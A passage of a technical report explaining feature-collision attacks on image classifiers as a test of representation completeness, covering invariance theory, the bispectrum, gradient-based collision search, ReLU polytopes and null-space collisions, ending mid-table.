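# Feature-collision attacks as a test of whether a neural network's representation is complete

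## What it means for a representation to be complete

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it by a rule learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds a score for each class. The numbers in between are called activations. A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes there from that input. This report also calls the representation the input's features.

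A representation is complete if no two inputs with an important difference between them have the same features. Complete representations can still discard unimportant details, as representations normally do. For example, recognising a chair rarely requires knowing the exact angle of the photograph, and discarding such details is a large part of what training achieves. High accuracy on ordinary test images does not show that a representation is complete, because those images may not include two importantly different inputs with the same features. A feature-collision attack searches for such a pair by altering a random input until its features match those of a chosen target. The tester then checks whether the altered input is equivalent to the target.

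Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) note in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* that if two inputs have equal activations at one layer, they have equal activations at every later layer and so get the same classification. This follows because a function returns equal values for equal arguments, but it requires the later layers to receive only those features. Some networks have connections that skip over layers, and if one of them carries information past the layer under test, two inputs can agree at that layer and still get different outputs.

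The phrase "feature collision" has an older use in work on poisoned training data. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) alter a training image almost invisibly until its features match those of a chosen test image, so that a network retrained on it misclassifies the test image. Feature collision as used here involves no retraining, and the colliding input need not resemble any particular image.

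### Equivalence comes first

We can call a shared representation a mistake only after we specify a rule for which differences between inputs the representation was meant to ignore. This rule, called the equivalence, sorts all possible inputs into classes and treats inputs in the same class as the same.

The rule for which inputs are equivalent often comes from a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each transformation, and the result of performing any two in succession. For example, the rotations of a picture about its centre form a group, and a turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 40 is a turn of 70. An input's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group produces, and two inputs are equivalent if they lie in the same orbit. An equivalence can also come from human judgement ("these two recordings contain the same word"), in which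 case it may not come from a group.

A network's representation is a map φ from inputs to features. It is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same features. It is complete if it is invariant and non-equivalent inputs always have different features, so that φ(x) = φ(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent. A collision is a pair of non-equivalent inputs with the same features, so a single collision shows that φ is not complete.

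Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a network that outputs zero for every input is invariant. Copying the input is enough to keep every input distinct. A map is injective if it gives different features for any two different inputs, and this is the same as completeness when only identical inputs count as equivalent. In *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning*, Dym and Gortler (2022) connect completeness to injectivity for groups in general by treating each orbit as a single point. A complete map is then one that is injective on the resulting set of points.

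Completeness is always relative to a stated equivalence, so the same map can be complete for one equivalence and incomplete for another. In *Bispectral Neural Networks*, Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce features that ignore an image's rotation and preserve everything else, then used those features to recognise handwritten digits. Two people's sevens are not rotations of each other, so features that are complete for rotation must keep them apart. That distinction is too fine for recognising digits, so the team added a further classifier to remove differences in handwriting. Equivalence under rotation can also be too coarse for digits, because a 6 turned upside down reads as a 9.

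### Two signals on three positions

Invariant maps can differ in what they discard. For example, suppose each signal is three numbers arranged in a ring, and two signals are equivalent if one is a cyclic shift of the other. The shifts of (0,1,2) are (0,1,2), (2,0,1) and (1,2,0). The signal (0,2,1) is not among them, so a complete map has to give it different features from (0,1,2).

| Feature map | (0,1,2) | (0,2,1) |
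|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Power spectrum | (9,3,3) | (9,3,3) |
| Bispectrum entry B(1,1) | +5.20i | −5.20i |
| Triple-correlation entry T(0,1) | 2 | 4 |

Every row is invariant under shifts. The sum and the maximum do not depend on the order of the numbers at all, so they cannot separate these signals. (Taking a maximum is nonetheless a standard way to build invariance into image networks.)

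The power spectrum looks much more informative, and it fails as well. It starts from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal f on n positions as a sum of waves:

F(k) = Σₓ f(x) · e^(−2πikx/n)

Each coefficient F(k) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave that goes round the ring k times, and its angle, or phase, gives the position of the crests. Shifting the signal by t positions multiplies F(k) by e^(−2πikt/n), which changes the phase and leaves the size alone. The power spectrum multiplies each coefficient by its complex conjugate, marked here with a bar:

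P(k) = F(k) · F̄(k) = |F(k)|²

The conjugate has the opposite factor, e^(+2πikt/n), so the two factors cancel in the product. But the product removes all of the phase, including the relative phases between waves, which hold much of a signal's structure. For (0,1,2) the coefficients are 3, −1.5+0.87i and −1.5−0.87i. For (0,2,1) the last two are swapped, and because both have a squared size of 3, the two signals give the same products.

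Collisions of this kind are easy to construct. *A semidiscrete version of the Citti-Petitot-Sarti model* (2017), a paper on a mathematical model of visual pattern recognition, describes how to do it by changing the phases of a signal's Fourier coefficients arbitrarily and transforming back. The new signal has the same power spectrum as the original, but is a shift of it only if the phase changes are proportional to frequency. On three positions, this method produces a continuous family of real signals with power spectrum (9,3,3). One of them is roughly (2.15, 0.42, 0.42), which has little in common with (0,1,2) beyond its sum.

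### Keeping the relative phases

The bispectrum multiplies three coefficients where the power spectrum multiplies two:

B(j,k) = F(j) · F(k) · F̄(j+k)

with j+k taken modulo n. After a shift by t the three terms pick up the factors e^(−2πijt/n), e^(−2πikt/n) and e^(+2πi(j+k)t/n), whose product is 1. The shift cancels again, but this time the result still depends on how the phases at frequencies j, k and j+k relate to each other.

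The triple correlation contains the same information without the complex numbers. It multiplies the signal by two shifted copies of itself and adds up the results:

T(a,b) = Σₓ f(x) · f(x+a) · f(x+b)

The triple correlation is shift-invariant because it sums over the whole ring, so shifting the signal only changes the order of the terms. Its entry T(0,1), the sum of f(x)² · f(x+1), differs between the signals (0,1,2) and (0,2,1). For the first it is 0·1 + 1·2 + 4·0 = 2, and for the second it is 0·2 + 4·1 + 1·0 = 4. The bispectrum is the Fourier transform of the triple correlation, so each determines the other. According to *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks* (Sanborn and Miolane, 2023), no polynomial invariant of lower degree is complete.

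Completeness requires all non-equivalent signals to get different values, which a single pair of signals with different values doesn't prove. For signals with three positions, we can check this by working backwards from the bispectrum. Suppose the signal is real and we know only three entries of its bispectrum: B(0,0) = 27, B(0,1) = 9 and B(1,1) = +5.20i. Since B(0,0) is |F(0)|² · F(0), F(0) must be 3. Since B(0,1) is F(0) · |F(1)|², the size of F(1) must be √3. For a real signal, F(2) is the conjugate of F(1), so B(1,1) is the cube of F(1). A non-zero complex number has three cube roots, 120 degrees apart, and shifting the signal by one position turns F(1) by exactly 120 degrees. The only possible signals are therefore the three shifts of (0,1,2). If B(1,1) is −5.20i instead, the same steps give the shifts of (0,2,1).

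*The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) describes the version for n positions, where n well-chosen entries are enough. The procedure recovers the coefficients one at a time, dividing B(1,k) by F(1) · F(k) to get F(k+1). The division is impossible if F(1) or F(k) is zero.

### Mirror images

The signals (0,1,2) and (0,2,1) are mirror images, and whether it is an error for the power spectrum to merge them depends on which transformations count as equivalences. If reflections count along with shifts, merging them is correct, and the bispectrum fails because it changes under reflection.

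*The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors* (Kakarala, 2009) describes the same situation with a three-dimensional model of a hand. Reflection turns a left hand into a right hand, which no rotation can do. Invariants built from the sizes of the Fourier coefficients were equal for the two hands to machine precision. The two hands' bispectra had a normalised difference of nearly 100 per cent on the entries that reflection affects. Someone who wants to tell left hands from right needs the bispectrum, but may prefer to ignore the difference when looking for hands of either kind.

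The power spectrum is still incomplete when reflections are allowed, because it gives the same output for (0,1,2) and (2.15, 0.42, 0.42), which are not shifts or reflections of each other. *The reflection invariant bispectrum* (2024) takes a different approach, adding each bispectrum entry to its mirror-image counterpart. In the small example, the sum is 0 for both (0,1,2) and its reflection (0,2,1), and about 10.4 for (2.15, 0.42, 0.42).

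Sanborn and colleagues divide the bispectrum by its own length to keep the numbers manageable, and they prove that the result is complete only up to a positive scaling of the signal. For example, (0,1,2) and (0,2,4) have the same features. This is a collision only if brightness matters, so a tester has to decide which signals count as equivalent before running the test.

### Kakarala's theorem and its exceptions

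The general result comes from Kakarala's 1992 doctoral thesis. If r is a function on a compact group, such as the cyclic shifts or the rotations of three-dimensional space, and every Fourier coefficient of r is invertible, then any function s with the same triple correlation as r is a copy of r moved by some element of the group. The coefficients are matrices for three-dimensional rotations, but for cyclic shifts they are numbers, so "invertible" means non-zero.

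The signals (10,5,0,5) and (8,9,2,1), defined on four positions, show why the condition is needed. They are not shifts or mirror images of each other, yet every entry of their triple correlations agrees (T(0,1), for instance, is 750 for both), and so does every entry of their bispectra. This happens because F(2), which here equals f(0) − f(1) + f(2) − f(3), is zero for both signals. Each bispectrum entry that would determine the phase of F(1) contains F(2) as a factor, so it is zero too. The maximum, a far cruder map, does distinguish the two signals.

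Such signals are rare. F(2) is zero only when the numbers in the even positions have the same total as those in the odd positions, and the signals with this property form a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space. The subspace has measure zero, so a signal drawn at random from any continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in it. A map is generically complete if it is complete for all inputs outside an exceptional set of measure zero. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition, which also requires that the exceptional set be closed and that the group map it to itself. The bispectrum is generically complete, and "complete" without qualification usually means this in papers about it.

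Sanborn and Miolane argue that the exception hardly matters, because in real images with noise there is no chance that a coefficient is exactly zero or a matrix is exactly non-invertible. Their argument is fair for photographs taken at random but weaker for a particular collection of data. Dym and Gortler point out that generic completeness does not carry over to subsets, because the whole collection may lie inside the exceptional set. A designer who balances the even and odd positions of every test signal would produce such a collection without meaning to.

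The argument is also about exact equality, but computers work to a tolerance. Changing the 10 in (10,5,0,5) to 10.01 makes F(2) nonzero, so the theorem applies and the exact collision with (8,9,2,1) disappears. But the features barely change, and the signals are as far from being shifts of each other as before. The theorem does not rule out such near-collisions, which are pairs of non-equivalent inputs whose features differ by less than a stated tolerance.

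The theorem's condition applies to r but not to s, so a tester can check it by computing only the target's Fourier coefficients. If none of them is zero, no function in the class that the theorem covers collides with the target under the exact bispectrum, and no search is needed.

*Orbit recovery from invariants of low degree in representations of finite groups* (2025) proves that, for finite groups, invariants of degree two and three determine the orbit of any vector whose transformed versions are linearly independent. This condition does not involve Fourier coefficients. The signal (10,5,0,5) does not meet it, because the signal and its shift by two positions add up to (10,10,10,10), and so do its other two shifts.

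Kakarala's theorem does not cover flat images rotated about their centre. His proof applies to functions on a group, and to functions on spaces such as the sphere, where the group can move any point to any other. Rotating a picture about its centre cannot move a pixel near the centre to the edge. Sanborn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no bispectrum defined for this case, and had their network learn one from data instead. *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (2025) has since proposed a rotation-invariant image descriptor that it presents as complete. A network with learned features usually has no proof of completeness, so the remaining option is to search for collisions.

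## How the attack is run, step by step

A feature-collision attack takes a trained network, keeps its weights fixed and changes the input. The tester chooses a layer, with feature map φ, and a target x₀. The search starts from a random input x and measures how far its features are from the target's:

L(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖²

The bars stand for the straight-line length of a vector, so L, called the loss, is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding features. It is zero exactly when the two inputs have the same features.

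Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient contains one number for each pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. Each step moves the pixels a little way against the gradient. Training a network uses the same calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the inputs alone. In symbols, the gradient is

∇L(x) = 2 · J(x)ᵀ · (φ(x) − φ(x₀))

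where J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. If a small change to x would leave every feature the same, the gradient has no component in that direction and the search does not make the change. Details that φ ignores therefore tend to keep the values they had in the random start.

The search stops when the features agree to within a tolerance, or after a set number of steps. The tester then checks whether the result is equivalent to the target. For a group G of transformations, the whole procedure is:

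```
given: feature map φ, group G, target x0,
       feature tolerance ε, input tolerance δ, step size η

t ← φ(x0)
for each restart:
    x ← random draw from the starting distribution
    for step = 1 to N:
        x ← x − η · (gradient of ‖φ(x) − t‖² with respect to x)
        x ← clip x to the allowed pixel range
        r ← ‖φ(x) − t‖ / ‖t‖
        if r ≤ ε: leave the inner loop
    if r > ε:
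        record "no match"
    else if (smallest ‖g·x0 − x‖ over all g in G) ≤ δ:
        record "equivalent to the target"
    else:
        record "collision or near-collision"
```

Perception researchers call a matched but non-equivalent input a metamer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use the word more broadly, for any optimised input whose features match the target's.

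### A run by hand

The three-position signals from the previous section are short enough to follow through a whole run. The target is (0,1,2), the equivalence is cyclic shifts, and the only feature is the maximum, so the target's feature is 2. If the random start is (0.3, −0.5, 1.1), its feature is 1.1 and the loss is (1.1 − 2)² = 0.81.

Only the third entry affects the maximum, so the Jacobian is (0, 0, 1) and the gradient is (0, 0, −1.8). With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the third entry by 0.18. Every later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

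| Step | Input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.100) | 0.81 |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.280) | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.424) | 0.33 |
| 10 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.903) | 0.009 |
| 31 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.999) | 0.0000008 |

The run converges on (0.3, −0.5, 2), which has the same maximum as the target. The first two entries have not moved at all.

To check for equivalence, we measure the distance from the result to the target's orbit. This is the distance to the nearest transformed copy of the target:

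d(x, x₀) = min over g in G of ‖g·x₀ − x‖

The shifts (0,1,2), (2,0,1) and (1,2,0) lie at distances of 1.53, 2.03 and 3.28 from the result. Even the smallest distance is large compared with the target's length of 2.24, so the run has found a collision. If reflections were also allowed, the nearest copy would be (1,0,2), at a distance of 0.86, and the run would still have found a collision.

The next run replaces the maximum with the triple correlation, which has four distinct entries on three positions. For the target, they are T(0,0) = 9, T(0,1) = 2, T(0,2) = 4 and T(1,2) = 0. If each entry counts once in the loss, the first gradient from the same start is about (−13.2, −17.9, −49.6), so all three input values change. With small steps, the run ends at the target, (0,1,2). Shifting the start by one position, to (1.1, 0.3, −0.5), shifts every step of the run in the same way, so it ends at (2,0,1).

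None of the Fourier coefficients of (0,1,2) is zero, so by Kakarala's theorem any run that reaches zero loss ends at a shift of the target. But a run may never reach zero loss. If it starts at (1,1,1), symmetry makes the three entries of the gradient equal, so the three entries of the signal stay equal and it never becomes a shift of (0,1,2). One reason to start from a random signal is that its entries are almost never all equal.

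### Checking equivalence in practice

The computer can try every shift of a short signal, but rotations of an image form a continuous family, so in practice it tries a finite set of angles. If these are whole degrees, a result rotated by half a degree will lie at some distance from every rotated copy. So will a result that differs only by the blurring that comes from rotating a grid of pixels. The input tolerance δ must be large enough to allow for both effects. Rotation also moves the image's corners out of the frame. To avoid this problem, Sanborn and colleagues set everything outside a central circle to zero when they prepared rotated images for training.

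The minimum must also cover every change that is meant to leave the features the same. The normalised bispectrum from the previous section does not depend on brightness, so a run with x₀ = (0,1,2) could correctly end at (0,2,4). That point is 2.24 from the nearest shift of x₀, and a tester who considered only shifts would wrongly report a collision. To avoid this, the tester can also minimise over a positive scale factor c, using ‖c·g·x₀ − x‖, which gives zero in this case.

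Sanborn and colleagues also require the network to assign the result and the target to the same class. This follows automatically when the features match exactly and the later layers receive only those features. It can fail when the features match only within a tolerance, because two inputs with nearly equal features can fall on opposite sides of a class boundary.

If human judgement defines the equivalence, no formula gives the distance, and people have to look at the results or listen to them.

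### Choosing the layer

Two inputs that collide at one layer also collide at the later layers that depend on it, but not necessarily at earlier ones. In the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, layers before the matched one generally had different activations for the two inputs. A collision early in a network is therefore a stronger result than a late one. For networks with connections that skip layers, the team attacked only the points where all the branches rejoin, so that no information could bypass the match.

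Invariance often appears only at a particular layer, so an attack even one layer earlier can miss the problem. Sanborn and Miolane describe networks that apply each filter to the image in several orientations. The layer that does this produces one number per orientation, and rotating the image shifts these numbers cyclically without changing their values. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest, so with eight orientations it reduces eight numbers per filter to one. An attack on the layer before pooling would reveal nothing about what the maximum discards. A rotated copy of the target would also count as a mismatch, because the features at that layer still depend on orientation.

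### Choosing the start and the number of restarts

Feather and colleagues start from white noise, in which each pixel is an independent random draw, to sample the matching inputs as broadly as possible without favouring any class of object. Much of the noise can remain at the end because directions that the features ignore keep their starting values. An input that looks like static can still be a collision, but it should not be read as a picture of what the network stores about the target. In the run by hand, 0.3 and −0.5 came from the random start and have nothing to do with (0,1,2).

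Starting the search close to the target weakens the test, because the search may return to the target. Different random starts can lead to different results, so testers usually run the search more than once. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, used two noise starts for each target. One collision is enough to show that the representation is incomplete, so the number of restarts matters most when the tester reports finding none.

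A report of that kind depends on how well the search works. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) warn in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a model may score well against an attack because it is robust or merely because the attack was poorly implemented. The search can run into trouble at a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU's gradient is zero wherever its input is negative, so the search has no gradient to follow when it needs to raise a feature that starts at zero. Feather and colleagues had difficulty matching ReLU layers for this reason, and solved the problem by setting the gradient to 1 everywhere at the matched layer only. This is legitimate because the altered gradient only guides the search, and whether the features match is still judged on the original network.

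### Choosing the tolerance

Gradient descent approaches a match without reaching it, so each run needs a rule for when the features are close enough. An absolute threshold on ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by a thousand makes every distance a thousand times smaller but discards no information. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, point out that a distance of 0.1 can be very large if the features of all images lie close together, while 100,000 can be very small if they are spread out.

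The pseudocode uses a relative tolerance, which divides the distance by the length of the target's feature vector. The result doesn't depend on units, but the test can still accept images whose features don't really match. If the features of all images share a large common part of length 1,000 and differ from one another by about 1, any two images agree to within about 0.1 per cent, and a tolerance of 1 per cent would count every pair as a match. Mahendran and Vedaldi divided their reported errors by the average distance between the features of different images, which avoids this problem.

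Feather and colleagues made a similar comparison. They measured how well the features agreed for a million random pairs of training examples, and kept a result only if its match to the target fell outside that range on each of three measures (two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio). Doing better than random pairs is a modest requirement, but their matches were generally much closer than that, with correlations near 1.

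For a network that is only approximately invariant, another useful baseline is the distance between the features of two equivalent inputs, such as an image and its rotation. If a non-equivalent input's features are closer to the target's than those of the target's rotations are, the network distinguishes that input from the target less well than it distinguishes inputs it should treat as the same.

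### Limiting the pixel values

Without limits, the search can produce pixel values that no image file can hold. The result (0.3, −0.5, 2) is not a valid signal if the entries represent brightness, which cannot be negative. Clipping the entries to the range from 0 to 2 at each step changes the result to (0.3, 0, 2). This is still a collision, and it is 1.04 from the nearest shift of the target. In other cases, a limit could exclude every collision the search would otherwise find.

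Clipping is the simplest way to keep pixel values within the allowed range. The report by Papernot and colleagues describes an alternative, a change of variables, in which the search adjusts an unrestricted number and a formula converts it into a pixel value within the range. Images are usually stored with 256 levels per colour, and rounding to those levels can disturb a very close match, so a tester should round the result and recompute its features before claiming a collision between image files.

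### Feature inversion and image priors

The search itself is older than its use as a test of completeness. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the idea of inverting a network by gradient descent on its input to work by Williams in 1986. They applied it to image networks in order to see what information survives at each layer, a technique known as feature inversion. Their objective adds a second term:

‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖² / ‖φ(x₀)‖² + λ · R(x)

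R is an image prior, a penalty that is small for images with the statistics of photographs, and λ sets its weight. The main prior sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images over noisy ones. Another term penalises extreme pixel values.

The team inverted 20 successive layers of an object-recognition network, using 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the early layers were close to the original photographs. Those from deep layers contained recognisable parts of objects, sometimes in several copies at different positions and sizes. When the team greatly reduced the prior's weight, the features still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. For the last layer, cutting the weight to a hundredth reduced the average error from 8.5 to 5.3 per cent of the typical distance between two images, so the more realistic reconstructions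 matched the features less closely.

A prior can reverse the result of a completeness test. In the example worked by hand, adding a smoothness penalty makes the search end at (2,2,2), which collides with the target, (0,1,2), because both have a maximum of 2. If the target had been (2,2,2), the same search would have returned the target and found no collision. The maximum would have discarded just as much information, but the prior would have supplied what was missing.

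Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main tests for this reason. When they added priors, people recognised the results somewhat more often, but the features matched less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty at the first ReLU layer of one network, only 2 of 400 results passed the matching criteria. A prior is useful for testing whether collisions occur among realistic images. That is a narrower question than whether the representation is complete over all possible inputs, so the tester should state which question the attack addresses.

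Another way to invert features is to train a second network to do it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered the colours and rough outlines of images this way, even from a classifier's final probabilities. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a network trained like this learns to predict an average of the natural images that could have produced the features. That average may not have those features itself. For example, the three shifts of (0,1,2) all have a maximum of 2, but their average is (1,1,1), which has a maximum of 1. Gradient descent on the input avoids this problem because it compares the result's own features with the target's.

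### Feature adversaries

Sabour and colleagues introduced a closely related attack in 2015 under the name of feature adversaries. It starts from a natural image s, usually of a different class from the target, and looks for a barely visible change that gives s the target's features. Papernot and colleagues describe it as minimising the distance between the features while keeping the change to every pixel below a small limit:

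minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| < δ for every pixel i

Here δ limits the change to the starting image s, whereas in the pseudocode it was the tolerance for equivalence. A successful result still looks like s. If s is far enough from the target's orbit, the result cannot be equivalent to the target, so there is no need to check equivalence after the search. With an unconstrained random start, the search can end at the target or one of its equivalents, because the objective does not penalize them.

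A feature adversary therefore tests whether a collision or near-collision exists very close to one particular image, while an attack with a free start can search much further away. Suppose the starting signal is again (0.3, −0.5, 1.1), the feature is the maximum, and no entry may change by more than 0.1. The maximum cannot rise above 1.2, so the attack fails to reach the target's value of 2. The collision at (0.3, −0.5, 2) still exists, but reaching it requires changing the third entry by 0.9.

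The difference also appears in real networks. Feather and colleagues found models whose vulnerability to feature adversaries did not correspond to how recognisable their free-start results were to people. A network that resists the small-change attack may still have many collisions further away.

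## Ordinary image classifiers: collisions that follow from the network's structure

Some collisions exist regardless of the weights a network has learned, so a tester can prove they exist without searching for them. A typical classifier takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and reduces these 150,528 numbers to 1,000 class scores. This reduction alone guarantees that some different images have the same scores, which is a collision if only identical images count as equivalent.

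### Counting dimensions

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If the layer has n inputs and only m outputs, with m smaller than n, there are at least n − m independent directions v for which Wv = 0. These directions span the null space of W. Adding one of them to the input does not affect the output:

W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx

For example, suppose an image has three pixels and a layer computes two features, the sum of the pixels and the first pixel minus the third. Adding any multiple of v = (1, −2, 1) to the image changes neither feature. The image (3,4,5) has the features 12 and −2, and so do (4,2,6) and every other image of the form (3+β, 4−2β, 5+β). If pixel values must lie between 0 and 8, β can take any value from −2 to 2.

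Whole networks are not linear, but Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, leads to the same conclusion. It implies that no continuous map from n dimensions to fewer than n is injective, and the usual operations in an image classifier are all continuous. The theorem also applies within any small region around an image, so the two colliding images it guarantees may be too similar for anyone to tell apart. A null direction is more informative, because we can move an image along it until some pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value.

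Both arguments assume that pixel values vary continuously. With 256 levels per colour, there are finitely many images, and a map from them can be injective even with a single output. For example, with three pixels a, b and c, the feature a + 256b + 65,536c is different for every image. The direction (256, −1, 0) is in this feature's null space, but no two images differ by it because pixel values only range from 0 to 255.

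If the features can also take only finitely many values, and there are fewer possible feature vectors than inputs, some inputs must collide, but finding them can still be hard. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies layers with random weights whose inputs and outputs are all +1 or −1. It gives a fast method for finding collisions when the activation is a sign function and there are few enough outputs. For an activation that switches sign many times, it proves that any algorithm that fixes the input's entries one after another has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a substantial share of their entries. It leaves open whether other algorithms do better. An earlier calculation for binary inputs, in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), predicts that collisions between such well-separated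 inputs disappear once the ratio of outputs to inputs passes a threshold, while collisions between nearly identical inputs remain.

### Counting orbits instead of images

A complete representation may merge equivalent inputs, so for a group of transformations we have to count the dimensions of the set of orbits.

When the equivalences form a finite group, a complete set of continuous features still needs at least as many features as the signal has entries. Suppose a signal has n entries and the equivalences are cyclic shifts. Around any signal without symmetry there is a ball so small that no two signals in it are shifts of each other. A continuous map to fewer than n features cannot be injective on that ball, so it gives the same features to two signals that are not equivalent. This is why no pair of continuous features, such as the sum and the maximum, can be complete for the signals on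 three positions.

Treating images as equivalent under a continuous family of transformations slightly lowers the number of features a complete map needs. If the orbits have k dimensions, we can replace the ball with a slice of n − k dimensions that meets each nearby orbit once, and the same argument shows that a complete map needs at least n − k features. Rotation about the centre has one parameter, and adding shifts in two directions makes three, though these transformations are only approximate on a pixel grid. Even with k = 3, a complete map needs at least 150,528 − 3 = 150,525 features, so the scores of a classifier with 1,000 outputs are incomplete for these equivalences too.

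The counting argument gives no such bound when people decide which inputs are equivalent. If two photographs count as equivalent whenever they show the same kind of object, a thousand kinds need only a thousand labels, so counting cannot show that a classifier merges different kinds.

### Regions that a ReLU merges

A layer with as many features as inputs is not necessarily injective. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units that compute max(a+b, 0) and max(a−b, 0). Its weight matrix is invertible, so it has no null directions. The input (1,3) produces 4 and −2 before the ReLU and the features (4,0) after it. But every input with a+b = 4 and a ≤ b produces the same features, including (0,4), (2,2) and (−10,14).

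Li and colleagues show that a colliding input must reproduce the target's value exactly at each unit where the target's feature is positive. At the silent units, where the target's feature is zero, the value before the ReLU can be zero or any negative number. If the layer has d inputs and the target activates p units, with p less than d, the exact conditions leave a flat space of at least d − p dimensions. The conditions on the silent units restrict this space to a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. The region is convex, so any weighted average of two points in it is also in it, and averaging a few corners with different weights gives infinitely many collisions.

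The rule also shows how wide a ReLU layer must be to avoid collisions. If an input x activates fewer than n units in a layer with n inputs and no constant terms, we can move x slightly in some direction without changing any feature. To avoid collisions, x and −x must therefore each activate at least n units. No unit is active for both, so the layer must have at least 2n units. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves this result and shows how to construct collision-free layers of exactly that width. Large layers with independent Gaussian weights must be wider, because they almost always have collisions at 3.3 units per input or fewer and almost always avoid them at 10.5 or more.

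These thresholds apply when inputs can be any real numbers. A ReLU layer that copies each pixel to its own unit maps all negative values to zero, but it is injective on ordinary images because their pixels are never negative. A leaky ReLU can also help because it multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of removing them. As Puthawala and colleagues note, this makes the layer injective whenever its weight matrix has no null directions, though near-collisions remain if the multiplier is close to zero.

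It can be very hard to determine whether a particular ReLU layer is injective. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so no method is fast for every layer unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking a proposed collision is much easier than ruling out all collisions, since the tester only has to compute the features of two inputs and compare them.

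### Finding the corners

To find the corners of a polytope, Li and colleagues minimise a loss with two parts. One part keeps the target's positive features at their values. The other pushes the pre-ReLU value of one chosen silent unit as far below zero as possible and holds the other silent units near zero. Choosing a different unit leads to a different corner. The feature-matching search described in the previous section isn't driven towards a corner, because its gradient vanishes as soon as the input enters the polytope. They conjecture that such searches usually stop near the boundary for this reason.

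Their first experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits and a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which had a test accuracy of 96.64 per cent. The target was a 7, and the features came from the first hidden layer. The team found two polytopes with five corners each, one by starting from the target and the other by starting from a different image. They then drew 2,000 random averages of the corners from each polytope, and the network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. The corners of the first polytope are 7s, but they are harder to read than the target, so a confidence of 1.0 is too high even there. The corners of the second polytope are clearly not 7s.

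The average distance between corners was 12 to 13 per cent of the average distance between two MNIST images. This network would have had collisions even without ReLUs, because a layer of 256 units that takes 784-pixel MNIST images as input has at least 528 null directions.

The team also attacked VGG-16, a 2014 classifier, at its first fully connected layer, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network again put all 2,000 samples from each polytope into the target's class, with average confidences between 0.963 and 0.996. The corners were hard to tell apart by eye, so the team ran another search that could only blend patches of existing photographs, drawn from a stock of 37 million. One search started from a picture of a church and matched the features of a cleaver. The corners now differed visibly, and the network classified all the samples as cleavers, with an average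 confidence of 0.80.

These are near-collisions. The check on the averaged images used only their class and confidence, so it is weaker than a comparison of features. Convexity also does not guarantee that the averages collide in VGG-16. The attacked layer comes after many nonlinear layers, so averaging two images does not average that layer's inputs.

The team also argues that training on more data cannot in general remove the polytopes, because they come from the activation function. That holds for narrow layers, but when a layer has at least twice as many units as inputs, its weights determine whether it is injective.

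### Null directions in the first layer

Newer designs use ReLUs less often, but all of them have weights, so Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, looked for collisions that come from the weights alone. If the first weight matrix has a lower rank than its number of inputs, it has a null direction φ. For any number β, the inputs x and x + βφ then have the same first-layer output and therefore the same features in every later layer. They call this method null-space search, although it needs only linear algebra and no gradient descent.

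The 2022 paper claimed that any layer with fewer outputs than inputs makes collisions inevitable. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, the extended version by Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), limits this claim to the first layer. A null direction in a later layer gives a collision only if some input produces the altered features. For example, suppose the first layer turns a number x into the pair (x, x) and the second layer keeps only the first member. The second layer has the null direction (0, 1), but moving from (x, x) along it gives a pair of unequal numbers, which no input produces, so the network as a whole is injective.

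The team examined 19 networks, with designs from 2012 to 2021, built for classification, for segmentation (labelling each pixel) and for locating objects. Fifteen had at least one null direction in the first layer. In most of these networks that layer is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters to every patch of the image, and the team counted directions for a single patch. The results for six of the classifiers follow closely from the sizes of their patches:

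| Network | Numbers per patch | Filters | Null directions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 84 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | 0 |
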